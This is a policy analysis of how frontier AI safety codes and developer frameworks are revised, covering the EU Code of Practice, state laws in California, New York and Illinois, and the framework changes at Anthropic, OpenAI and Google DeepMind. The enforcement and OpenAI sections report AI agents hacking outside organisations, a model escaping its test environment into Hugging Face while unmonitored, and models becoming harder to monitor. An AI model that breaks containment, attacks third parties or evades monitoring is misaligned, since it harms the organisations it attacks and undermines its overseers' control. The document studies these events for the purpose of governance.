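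The Panel can issue alerts about particular models, but it has no equivalent power to demand a review of the Code. It can still influence how signatories apply the Code, because they must consider relevant information from the Panel when they list a model's risks. They would therefore have to consider a warning about a new kind of risk even if the text of the Code had not changed.

### The two-year review and the drafters' requests

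The Commission promises the two-year review in its questions and answers, but neither the Act nor the Code mentions it. The answers add that the AI Office "may propose a streamlined process for reviews and updates as needed". If the two years run from publication, the first review is due by 10 July 2027, and it could end without any change. The answers do not say who would draft a new version, how long the public comment period would be, or what would happen to a signatory that rejected the new version.

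The drafters had wanted more provision for review. Appendix 2 of their *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, gave the AI Office recommendations on reviewing and adapting the Code. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, welcomed the appendix because the draft mostly collected safety practices that companies already followed or had promised, and regular updates offered a way to make the Code stricter later. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, welcomed it in its comments, *EU AI Act* (2025), for nearly the opposite reason. If a review was coming, the Code did not have to predict the technology years ahead, and developers could concentrate on the most immediate risks.

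Both hopes depended on the updates happening, and the final Code has no such appendix. Appendix 2 now explains how a developer can show that a model is no more dangerous than an older one. The drafters moved their advice to the statement that accompanied the European Commission's final chapter, which is not binding.

| What the drafters asked for | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regular reviews, for example every two years | Promised in the Commission's questions and answers, without a procedure |
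| Emergency updates that take effect at once, in very rare cases | No provision in Article 56, the Code or the questions and answers |
| Running guidance on how to comply | Exists, in reports and in meetings with signatories |
| A technical foresight unit | The Scientific Panel and the AI Office's technology briefings do part of the work |
| A change to the compute threshold or its scope | Threshold unchanged in July 2026 |
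| A reporting channel for whistleblowers | Exists |

Emergency updates are the hardest of these to add to a voluntary code, because an update that takes effect immediately would commit companies to text they have not seen. The AI Office does not need one to deal with a single dangerous model, since it can use its powers under the Act to demand information, test the model and eventually have it taken off the market. The lack of emergency updates matters more when something fails for every developer at the same time, for example if researchers discover that models can recognise a test that all the Model Reports rely on. The AI Office could warn signatories the same day, but it would have to argue that the existing text already obliges them to act.

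The foresight unit was meant to address a problem the drafters had seen firsthand. They wrote that the AI Office had excellent staff, but that these staff were always working to urgent deadlines, so "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". The drafters also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. By October 2026 the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

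### Guidance between versions

In the preamble to the safety chapter, signatories accept that they should interpret the chapter in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act. New guidance can therefore change what a commitment means in practice. Two of the guidance documents issued so far concern parts of the Code that leave a lot unspecified.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, covers Commitment 8, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The Code names four responsibilities, which are overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the risk owners, and providing assurance that the arrangement works. The report interprets the wording using standard EU legal methods, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with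 priorities and a checklist. It was published more than 15 months after the Code and almost three months after fines became possible.

The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators. The Code's standard for evaluators is loose. They need "significant domain expertise" and skill and experience in evaluating models, and a developer may go without an outside evaluator if an early search finds nobody qualified. A stricter reading of "qualified" would let developers use that exception more often, so guidance on the term could raise or lower the amount of outside testing.

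The AI Office also gives guidance orally in the Signatory Taskforce, a forum it chairs for companies that have signed the Code. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026. The Taskforce discussed how data on real-world use could supplement developers' pre-release tests. It also discussed marginal-risk clauses, which some developers put in their Frameworks so that they can change their safety approach if competitors release increasingly capable and possibly unsafe models. The reasoning is that one company's caution achieves little if the same danger is already on the market.

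A marginal-risk clause is an update rule that weakens safeguards. If three developers have such clauses and one releases a model without its usual safeguards, the other two may relax theirs, which gives the first no reason to return to its old standard. The AI Office told the Taskforce that developers should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and accompanied by safeguards. That was sensible, but the Code contains no such test. Measure 4.2 lets a signatory proceed only if it has determined that the risks from its model are acceptable, and makes no exception for what competitors do. The AI Office was arguably loosening the text by discussing when an exception might be justified, and it did so in a meeting where academics and civil society groups have no seats.

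### Frameworks

Measure 1.3 of the Code requires each signatory to assess its Framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Framework, or its compliance with it, "has been or will be materially undermined". The Code's examples include a change in how the company develops models, a serious incident or near miss with its own or a similar model, and safeguards becoming less effective.

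In the assessment, the developer considers whether its Framework suits its current models and those it expects over the next 12 months. It also lists each time it broke the Framework, with the reasons, and makes a plan if it might do so again. If the Framework needs changing, the developer must update it without undue delay, add a changelog that explains how and why, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the updated version within five business days of approving it.

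The changelogs could provide useful evidence about the Code, much as repeated departures from the stable funding rule led the Basel Committee to review that rule. If four developers drop the same kind of evaluation within a few months, it has probably stopped working, and the AI Office can see this without running any tests.

Measure 4.1 also requires developers to update the Framework as their models advance. Developers sort their models into risk tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, and must always have at least one tier that the model has not reached. A developer with three tiers whose new model reaches the third must define a fourth. Without this rule, every later model would be placed in the top tier, however dangerous it was. But the developer defines the fourth tier itself, and can set the threshold so high that no model reaches it for a long time.

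Developers may base their estimates of when they will reach the next tier on forecasts made jointly with other developers. These joint forecasts would help whoever revises the Code. If three companies expect to reach a dangerous level of hacking ability in 6, 9 and 18 months, the AI Office knows it has about six months to prepare. But each company defines its own tiers, and the forecasts would have to refer to the same level of ability. The Taskforce is the natural place to agree on common tiers.

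### Model Reports

A Model Report must explain why the risks from a model are acceptable. Under Measure 7.2, it must also state the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would fail. For example, a developer might argue that its model's risks are acceptable because the model cannot complete an attack on a company network without an expert's help. The developer might then state in the report that this argument would fail if somebody released a tool that provided that help.

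Under Measure 7.6 of the Code, the grounds for updating a Model Report include a material change in the model's capabilities or use, and serious incidents involving the model or a similar one. An update may also be due because researchers have found a much better way to evaluate models, or have shown that earlier results are poor evidence of behaviour outside the test. A developer may therefore have to redo its assessment even if the model has not changed.

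For a developer that releases its best model on 1 March, a year might look like this:

- On 15 June outside researchers publish a way of prompting the model that makes it much better at hacking. The developer must update its report "within a reasonable amount of time".
- On 1 August the developer wants to connect the model to a new tool that materially changes what it can do. It must finish a full reassessment and the updated report before it does so.
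- By 1 September it must send the AI Office an updated report in any case, because the model is among its most capable.

The six-month duty does not apply if the developer will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model has not changed since the last report. An unchanged model therefore needs no update under this duty, even if the methods for testing it have improved. The clause on better evaluation methods still applies, but only if the developer itself has reason to believe that its justification has been weakened. A developer that does not read the new research, or is not persuaded by it, may see no need to do anything.

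Another exception concerns models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Any model on the market before the Code came out can serve as the reference, even if it never went through the Code's full assessment, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. If the reference later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it had skipped, about as long as time horizons take to triple at the current rate.

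Developers can also use a small form of interim guidance. A signatory acting in good faith may send its full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim one without delay. The interim report must justify releasing the model and describe any changes in the wider risk landscape covered by Measure 7.5, such as a new way of scaling up models, a more efficient architecture, or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow.

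Measure 7.5 is the closest thing the Code has to a trigger for revision. It requires developers to tell the AI Office when a change affects how the Code's measures work, and developers usually learn of such changes months before anyone else. The AI Office is not required to reconsider the measures in response.

### "At least state of the art"

The Code stays current largely by requiring signatories to use methods that are at least state of the art when they evaluate models, describe how harm could occur, estimate the risk, and try to bring out a model's full abilities. The glossary defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is whatever method the developers of such models accept as best at the time.

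Suppose a developer measures hacking ability in August 2025 with the best test available. If it runs the same test on a new model a year later, after researchers have published a much harder one, it may be in breach, even though nobody has drafted, consulted on or signed a new text. Lobbyists also have no draft to attack when the requirements change this way.

Nobody has the job of saying when the state of the art has changed, whereas ICH's expert groups do this for the limits they maintain. Under Measure 10.1 of the Code, a developer records why it considers a method state of the art, and the AI Office may ask for the record. A disagreement about whether the method qualifies would therefore come to light only if the AI Office asked, perhaps a year after the model's release.

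Even well-informed people can find the date hard to determine. A developer that promptly followed OpenAI's advice to move from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro would have replaced one faulty test with another.

The definition also gives developers a lot of influence over their own standard. If they all use a weak test, that test may count as best practice, because the glossary defines best practice by what they accept. The state of the art has to go beyond best practice, but much of the relevant research takes place inside the same companies, which need not publish it. Hugging Face made a related objection to the third draft, which left developers to decide what "harmful" and "manipulation" mean, although their commercial interests may conflict with public health. It argued that where there is no scientific consensus, a large company can always produce vaguely relevant results, while a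 small one that relies on shared research cannot show that it has done enough.

In its March 2025 comments, Hugging Face gave the Code's idea of loss of control as an example of something closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. That example is less convincing now, because in the autumn of 2026 the AI Office was questioning two developers about real cases.

Disagreement among experts makes "state of the art" harder to apply, but the phrase is still usable. Experts may disagree about which of five new tests is best and still agree that a test on which every model scores 98% is useless. EU data protection law has long used the same phrase for security measures, and regulators have gradually clarified its meaning through guidance and decisions. The AI Office could do this much faster by publishing a short list of evaluation methods it no longer accepts every few months.

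The phrase "state of the art" can update how a developer carries out a duty, but it can't create a new one. For example, if it became important for developers to report how many copies of a model they run internally, no reading of the phrase would require them to report it.

The Code's security commitment adjusts without amendment and leaves less room for argument. Signatories need not protect a model against theft under the Code if it is less capable than some model that anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. This threshold rises whenever someone releases a more capable open model. Applying it still requires comparing capabilities, but outsiders can at least test the downloadable model.

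### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, which made Brussels the world's top AI regulator, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office had been very cooperative until then, but now expects developers to have their documents ready. Developers whose models carry systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties.

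According to Mätzler, the AI Office expects a developer either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If that is right, the AI Office judges even non-signatories by the Code, and refusing a stricter second version would gain a company less than it seems. An outdated Code would also do more harm, because it would be the standard for every developer.

In the first hard case, which the drafters had foreseen in general terms, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called the existing rules perfectly adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Five days later Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies,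 and that the cases raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

On a natural reading, the Code covers models that a company never releases. Signatories must manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. Loss of control is one of the four risks they must always assess, and they must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. But the Commission maintains that the Code creates no duties beyond those in the Act. If the Act's duties began only when a company put a model on the market, a signatory could argue that the Code's words about development do not bind it for a model it never released. Closing that gap would require an amendment to the Act, since revising the Code would not be enough.

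The Scientific Panel contributed questions to a further round of requests. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the AI Office asked the two companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Signatories should already have given the AI Office much of this information in incident reports and Model Reports. The AI Office may only have been checking those documents, or they may have contained too little information.

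Critics have concentrated on enforcement. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The groups call for full enforcement of the Act and the Code, including fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also ask the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers declare about their computing power and evaluation results. Verification matters for updating because nearly every clause that keeps Frameworks and Model Reports current depends on a developer's own judgment.

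### Signs of a first review

By November 2026 the AI Office was collecting the sort of evidence that a review of the Code would need. On 16 November it briefed the Advisory Forum, which includes companies and civil society groups, on technological developments, covering capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The AI Board received a similar briefing two days later. On 23 November the Scientific Panel discussed its first work on evaluations and on the Code's four main risks. Uuk and the Commission do not mention a review of the Code in their accounts of these meetings.

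The first version of the code took about nine months to draft. At that pace, work on a second version would have had to start in October 2026 for it to appear by July 2027. If work starts after the AI Board's next meeting, expected in early March 2027, the same pace would produce a text in December 2027, almost two and a half years after the first. The drafters thought a review could be lighter than the original process, which would save some time. The Commission has also promised only a review by July 2027, so it could meet that commitment without producing a new text.

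The advantage of waiting a little is that the investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic should show which commitments failed, which ones the companies ignored, and which were too vague to enforce. Reviewers in the autumn of 2026 would have had to guess. But the AI Office would be unwise to wait until the cases are closed, because disputes between the Commission and large technology companies often last for years. It could start the review with the companies' answers to its requests, most of which it should have long before the cases close.

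## Updating under US state laws and in developers' own Frameworks

The EU Code specifies what a Framework must cover and when its developer must reassess it. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish and follow a Framework but leave most of its content to them, so the companies are largely responsible for keeping the rules current. They have been revising their Frameworks since 2023, mostly before any law required them to have one.

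### What state officials can change

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Only the legislature can change either number. Every year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether and how to update the definitions. Earlier drafts gave the state's Attorney General power to make rules on the definitions, but the final version dropped that power, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

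Advice published on 1 January 2027 might lead to a bill that the governor signs that autumn, and most California laws take effect on the following 1 January, so the ordinary route takes at least a year. Still, the statute requires a named public body to review the definitions by a fixed date, which EU law does not do for the Code. California's Office of Emergency Services also has a small power of its own to accept a federal reporting scheme in place of the state's incident reports.

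New York's officials can do more. The final version of the RAISE Act, signed on 27 March 2026, gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says the department may consider additional reporting and publication requirements. It could, for example, make developers report how many copies of a model they run internally. Reinterpreting "state of the art" could not add that duty to the EU Code. A New York agency normally has to take comments on a proposed rule for at least 60 days, so a new duty would take months rather than years. The office probably can't change which companies the law covers, because the statute defines them.

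New York's legislators revised the RAISE Act before it applied to anyone. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they replaced a compute test for large developers with California's revenue test, delayed enforcement until January 2027 and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. An earlier amendment had already removed a requirement to hire outside auditors.

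Illinois revived mandatory audits with SB 315, which requires a developer with more than $500 million in revenue to have an independent third party audit its compliance every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start of both the audits and the duty to have a Framework. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes this as a compliance audit with no counterpart in California or New York. Such an audit can show that a developer broke its promises but is much less likely to show that they were too weak, and a developer that promises little will find it easy to pass.

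### Speed without a common minimum

Under this arrangement, a developer that learns a test no longer works can change its Framework the next day, without a vote or consultation. If the change is material, SB 53 gives the developer 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. If a legislature had written the test into law, developers would probably still have to run it years later.

The drawback is that two companies can obey the same law and do very different things. Suppose one developer adds safeguards when a model can take over a small, undefended computer network, and another waits until a model can break into a well-defended one. Claude Mythos Preview, which took over an undefended network in a UK government test, would trigger the first company's safeguards but not necessarily the second's. Both companies would comply with SB 53, which prescribes no particular standards for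 what developers disclose, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The second company could also raise its threshold further, as long as it published its reasons.

A law that enforces companies' published commitments also gives them a reason to make those commitments vaguer. Anthropic limits what the law covers in another way. According to a footnote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it addresses statutory requirements such as SB 53's in separate compliance documents, so changing its best-known policy need not change what California can enforce. California's fines are also small, with a maximum of $1 million per violation, or at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that the main duties cover.

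### Anthropic's eight revisions

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the longest record. The first version, in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which matched levels of capability with safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic has since published eight revisions, five of them after the EU Code came out. The policy's changelog gives a reason for most changes. The last column of the table is a judgment about each change's effect, which Anthropic might dispute.

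| Version | Main change | Stated reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full evaluations every six months instead of three | Three months forced teams to rush | Looser |
| 2.0, October 2024 | New threshold for models that speed up AI research | Progress could outrun evaluation | Stricter |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New weapons threshold; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Thresholds do not come in neat levels | Mixed |
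| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Many required safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry; regular Risk Reports | One company's pause might leave careless rivals in front | Looser limits, stricter reporting |
| 3.1, April 2026 | AI research threshold refers to the overall pace of progress | Readers found the wording unclear | Looser |
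| 3.2, April 2026 | Trustees can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | None in the changelog | Stricter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel weapons | Closer fit to the threat | Unclear |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Steady progress does not cross the AI research threshold; redactions must be disclosed | Threshold hard to put into practice | Mixed |

Some of the changes loosened requirements that Anthropic had just failed to meet. Anthropic's (2026) review of the first year lists four shortfalls. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and the new version doubled the interval between rounds. The old policy also required a safety buffer, so that a test would give warning well before a model became dangerous, even if developers scaled the model up sixfold. Anthropic's tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, and the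 new version dropped the sixfold figure.

The change to the sixfold buffer was better justified than the change to the three-month interval. Nobody could measure a sixfold buffer with any confidence, so the requirement gave false comfort. The three-month interval was possible to meet, though it took a lot of staff time. Anthropic's argument that less frequent tests would be better tests was reasonable but also convenient for the company. Anthropic described all four shortfalls as posing minimal risk.

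Version 2.2 also attracted suspicion because of its timing. It narrowed the security standard for ASL-3, the third safety level, on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which the company applied that standard.

Other revisions fixed drafting problems. The current weapons threshold depends on whether a well-funded team could use a model in place of one of a few hundred leading specialists, compared with a world that had only the best AI models of 2023. If the comparison were instead with the previous year's models, each new model might add only a little help, and the industry could pass the danger point in small steps without any single model crossing the threshold.

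Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Anthropic promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no notice, whereas the Basel Committee normally gives them 90 days to comment on a draft. Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December 2026, and the page still listed version 3.4 as the latest.

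### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 as a beta and replaced it in April 2025. The second version reduced four risk levels to two, "High" and "Critical", which was mostly a reorganisation. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. OpenAI loosened the Framework by moving persuasion from the catastrophic risks it tracks to its ordinary usage policies. It also tightened the Framework by adding reports on whether its safeguards work. Under this version, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the result.

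In August 2026 OpenAI announced another rewrite of its Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company thought the existing version, most of which dated from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that two events had made the growing risks clear. One of its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, and an unreleased model called Astra seemed close to the Critical level for hacking.

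OpenAI changed its practice without waiting for the new text. The model that escaped had been unmonitored because the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI therefore began to require a system that checks every token (roughly, every word fragment) a model processes and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. According to Constantin, this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost. It became compulsory for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on all of OpenAI's most capable models.

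On 1 September OpenAI decided that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had put at this level, and the old Framework's stricter safeguards applied to it.

It was less clear who was writing the replacement. The *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the company disputes this.

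Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which dates from May 2024, sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The February 2025 revision added recommended security levels and an approach to models that deliberately deceive their operators. The September 2025 revision added a level for harmful manipulation and extended safety reviews beyond external releases to some large-scale internal uses. Google DeepMind said such uses could also be risky when a model can speed up AI research. Both revisions mainly tightened the Framework, though Google's own governance bodies still decide whether its safeguards are adequate. OpenAI had moved manipulation out of its own Framework five months before Google DeepMind added it, and state law allows both choices.

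### When a competitor is less careful

All three companies have said that their safeguards may depend on what other developers do, as in the marginal-risk clauses that the AI Office discussed with signatories of the Code.

OpenAI's April 2025 Framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, and it must announce the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's February 2025 Framework is less specific, stating that adoption of its protocols may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones.

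Anthropic's clause works the other way round. Since version 3.0, its strictest promises apply only when it knows enough about its competitors. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model that crosses the AI research threshold, it will delay its own model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. If a competitor finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

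Anthropic has not promised to delay when a close rival has weaker safeguards, which is the case that worries people most. It can argue that its model adds little to the risk others already create. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report, which must compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors'.

The difference matters most when a company is unsure what its rivals are doing, as it usually is. OpenAI's text requires the company to confirm a change before it loosens any safeguards, so they stay in place while it is unsure. Anthropic's promise to delay does not apply when the company is unsure, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in cases the promise does not cover. OpenAI's version is the safer default, but OpenAI judges for itself whether its conditions are met.

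### Do companies move thresholds as their models approach them?

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, expects that if a model technically crosses a company's threshold but seems harmless, the company will modify the threshold or find some other way to ignore the crossing. He wants companies to honour thresholds even then, because a commitment that companies drop whenever it becomes inconvenient isn't worth much. He also expects companies to act when a model is obviously risky but has not technically crossed a threshold.

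The companies reply that they drew the early thresholds before anyone understood the risks. In 2024, for example, Anthropic decided that reaching its first threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own did not justify the ASL-3 safeguards, and made it a prompt for further testing instead. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal Effective Altruism Forum post defending the February 2026 rewrite, adds that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

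The threshold for AI research is a fair test of both views, because outsiders examined it before and after the change. Anthropic considers it crossed if its models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress in a way that seems likely to accelerate further. The dispute is about the second condition.

In the February 2026 wording, AI had to compress two years of progress into one. This could mean doubling the pace at which models improve or doubling researchers' productivity. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, a combined improvement of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the pace of improvement would give 9 × 9 = 81 times in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would give only 3 × 9 = 27 times, if it made algorithms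 improve twice as fast. In April Anthropic chose the first reading, which is much harder to meet.

On 8 July it settled another question. The pace now has to be double both the pace that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help:

required pace = 2 × max(expected pace without AI, fastest past pace without AI).

Suppose the fastest past pace was 10 points a year on some index. Computing power then becomes scarce, so people alone would manage only 4 points a year, but AI adds another 6. Progress is two and a half times as fast as it would be without AI, but it is still 10 points a year, and the threshold requires 20. Anthropic does not count this case because the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway improvement, and a steady pace gives little sign of that.

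The timing supports the charge. Anthropic had admitted in February that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier version of the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. The July revision came one week before the date on which Anthropic's next report assessed its models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold.

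Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that, by METR's calculation, the figures in Anthropic's private report implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. An error of 1.5% would bring that to 2, the speed-up the threshold requires. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold, which also requires AI to be a plausible cause of the speed-up.

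On 10 November, four months after the revision, Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It did not think its newest released model had crossed the threshold, but the revised wording included the word "expect", and Anthropic relied on the progress it expected from future models. If Anthropic had changed the wording to avoid crossing, it would hardly have used that wording to cross early.

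But crossing the threshold had also come to require less of Anthropic. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Since February 2026, crossing the threshold has mainly required security research, detailed logging of AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and outside review. These duties are substantial, but Anthropic can carry them out while it keeps building models. The February rewrite therefore loosened the policy far more than the July wording did. Anthropic justified the rewrite by citing competition and said little about badly drawn thresholds.

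The July wording still has a weakness that the bad-drafting defence does not cover. A threshold designed to detect acceleration will miss cases where people lose track of AI's work while the overall pace stays the same. That might happen in the example above, where AI does more than half of the work that moves the field forward, and Anthropic warns in its own filing that it may lose visibility into some processes.

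On balance, the reply explains the July change better than the charge does. The charge is still a good reason not to let the company make such a change alone, because an outsider with access to the evidence could have confirmed the innocent explanation before the change took effect. METR's review came four months later, and Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing the forecasts that the November decision was partly based on.

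On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its policy did not clearly require this. OpenAI likewise applied its Critical threshold to Astra two weeks after announcing a rewrite, although it could have changed the threshold first. Both companies' actions fit Mowshowitz's second prediction at least as well as the first. But Anthropic's pause was voluntary, so the company can also choose to end it.

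### Basel without a supervisor

A bank can measure its risks with its own internal model if its supervisor permits, but it cannot change the 8% minimum. A developer that revises its Framework can change the measure, the minimum and what happens when it falls below the minimum. A bank with the same powers that expected to report a ratio of 7.5% could lower its minimum to 7% the week before reporting and publish its reasons within a month.

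A developer revising its own Framework needs to win over only its own board, so capture is hardly necessary. The remaining pressure comes from employees, outside reviewers and people who read the changelog. Anthropic promises to show each full Risk Report to at least 200 employees, although until July 2026 it had promised to show it to all staff with ordinary clearance. It has also promised not to make the goals in its public safety roadmap less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them, but its policy contains no such promise about thresholds.

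Developers have an advantage over Basel because they learn first when a test has stopped working and can act on it within weeks. Large banks in the biggest markets were still using the 2009 trading rules seventeen years later. Anthropic's changelog also explains its changes more fully than many regulators explain theirs. A common rule that took the power to revise away from developers altogether would lose much of this.

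Some developers now want at least part of that power to move elsewhere. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that Anthropic's chief executive published on the day of the pause, outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators embedded in the companies. The law would also govern the overall pace of development and limit how fast AI could improve itself. Meanwhile, Anthropic is writing another document of its own, a policy framework on the pace of AI development, which it plans to finish by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

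## A revision procedure for frontier AI codes, tested against objections

A developer can rewrite its own Framework in weeks, but nobody outside the company has to agree that the new version is as safe as the old one. Many countries accept the Basel and ICH rules, but changing those rules takes years. A good revision procedure for frontier models would update technical details almost as fast as a developer can, without letting the developer decide alone.

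The proposal below is for the EU Code, which already has signatories, a supervisor and a review due by July 2027. New York's new AI office could use most of it too.

### Lasting principles and fast-changing annexes

The next version of the Code should have two layers. The main text would contain the duties, such as testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack, and would change every few years. Annexes would contain what goes out of date quickly, such as which tests count as evidence, which no longer do, and the boundaries of common risk tiers. ICH already divides E6(R3) into principles and annexes, and it updates the solvent limits in Q3C without revising the method for setting them.

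Different bodies could write the two layers, as *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* recommends. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts who write or use AI standards, with fairness in large language models as the case study. Interviewees respected traditional bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), but an ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months. ISO has faster routes, such as approving an outside organisation's existing specification, but these are still slow for AI and involve less scrutiny, which makes capture easier. Attempts to include more people had slowed the work further, partly because newcomers reopened nearly settled questions. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that standards bodies should handle "trailing-edge" issues, where practice is well established, and leave "leading-edge" specifications to quicker partners, such as industry consortia and government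 AI safety institutes.

The evidence that standards bodies are slow is convincing, but fairness is unusually hard to standardise. One interviewee pointed out that a standard based on an American rule of thumb for discrimination would be illegal to use in Britain. Hardly anyone disputes that breaking into a stranger's network is harmful, so experts might agree on a hacking test sooner than on a fairness test. Industry consortia are quick, but partly because they work closely with the companies concerned, so a public institute such as the UK's AI Security Institute would be a safer choice to draft the Code's annexes.

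With two layers, the important decisions may move into the annexes, where fewer people are watching. When the Basel governors loosened the liquidity rule in 2013, they kept its principle but reduced the withdrawals it told banks to assume. The main text should therefore allow an annex to replace a test or move a tier boundary, but not to remove a duty or drop a risk from the list.

Companies might also object that they never signed the later annexes. Signing the next version could therefore include accepting future annex changes within those limits. A company could still reject a particular change if it published its reasons and showed another way to meet the duty. Some companies might refuse to sign on these terms, but they would gain little if Mätzler is right that the AI Office expects non-signatories to match the Code anyway.

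### Reviews by the calendar

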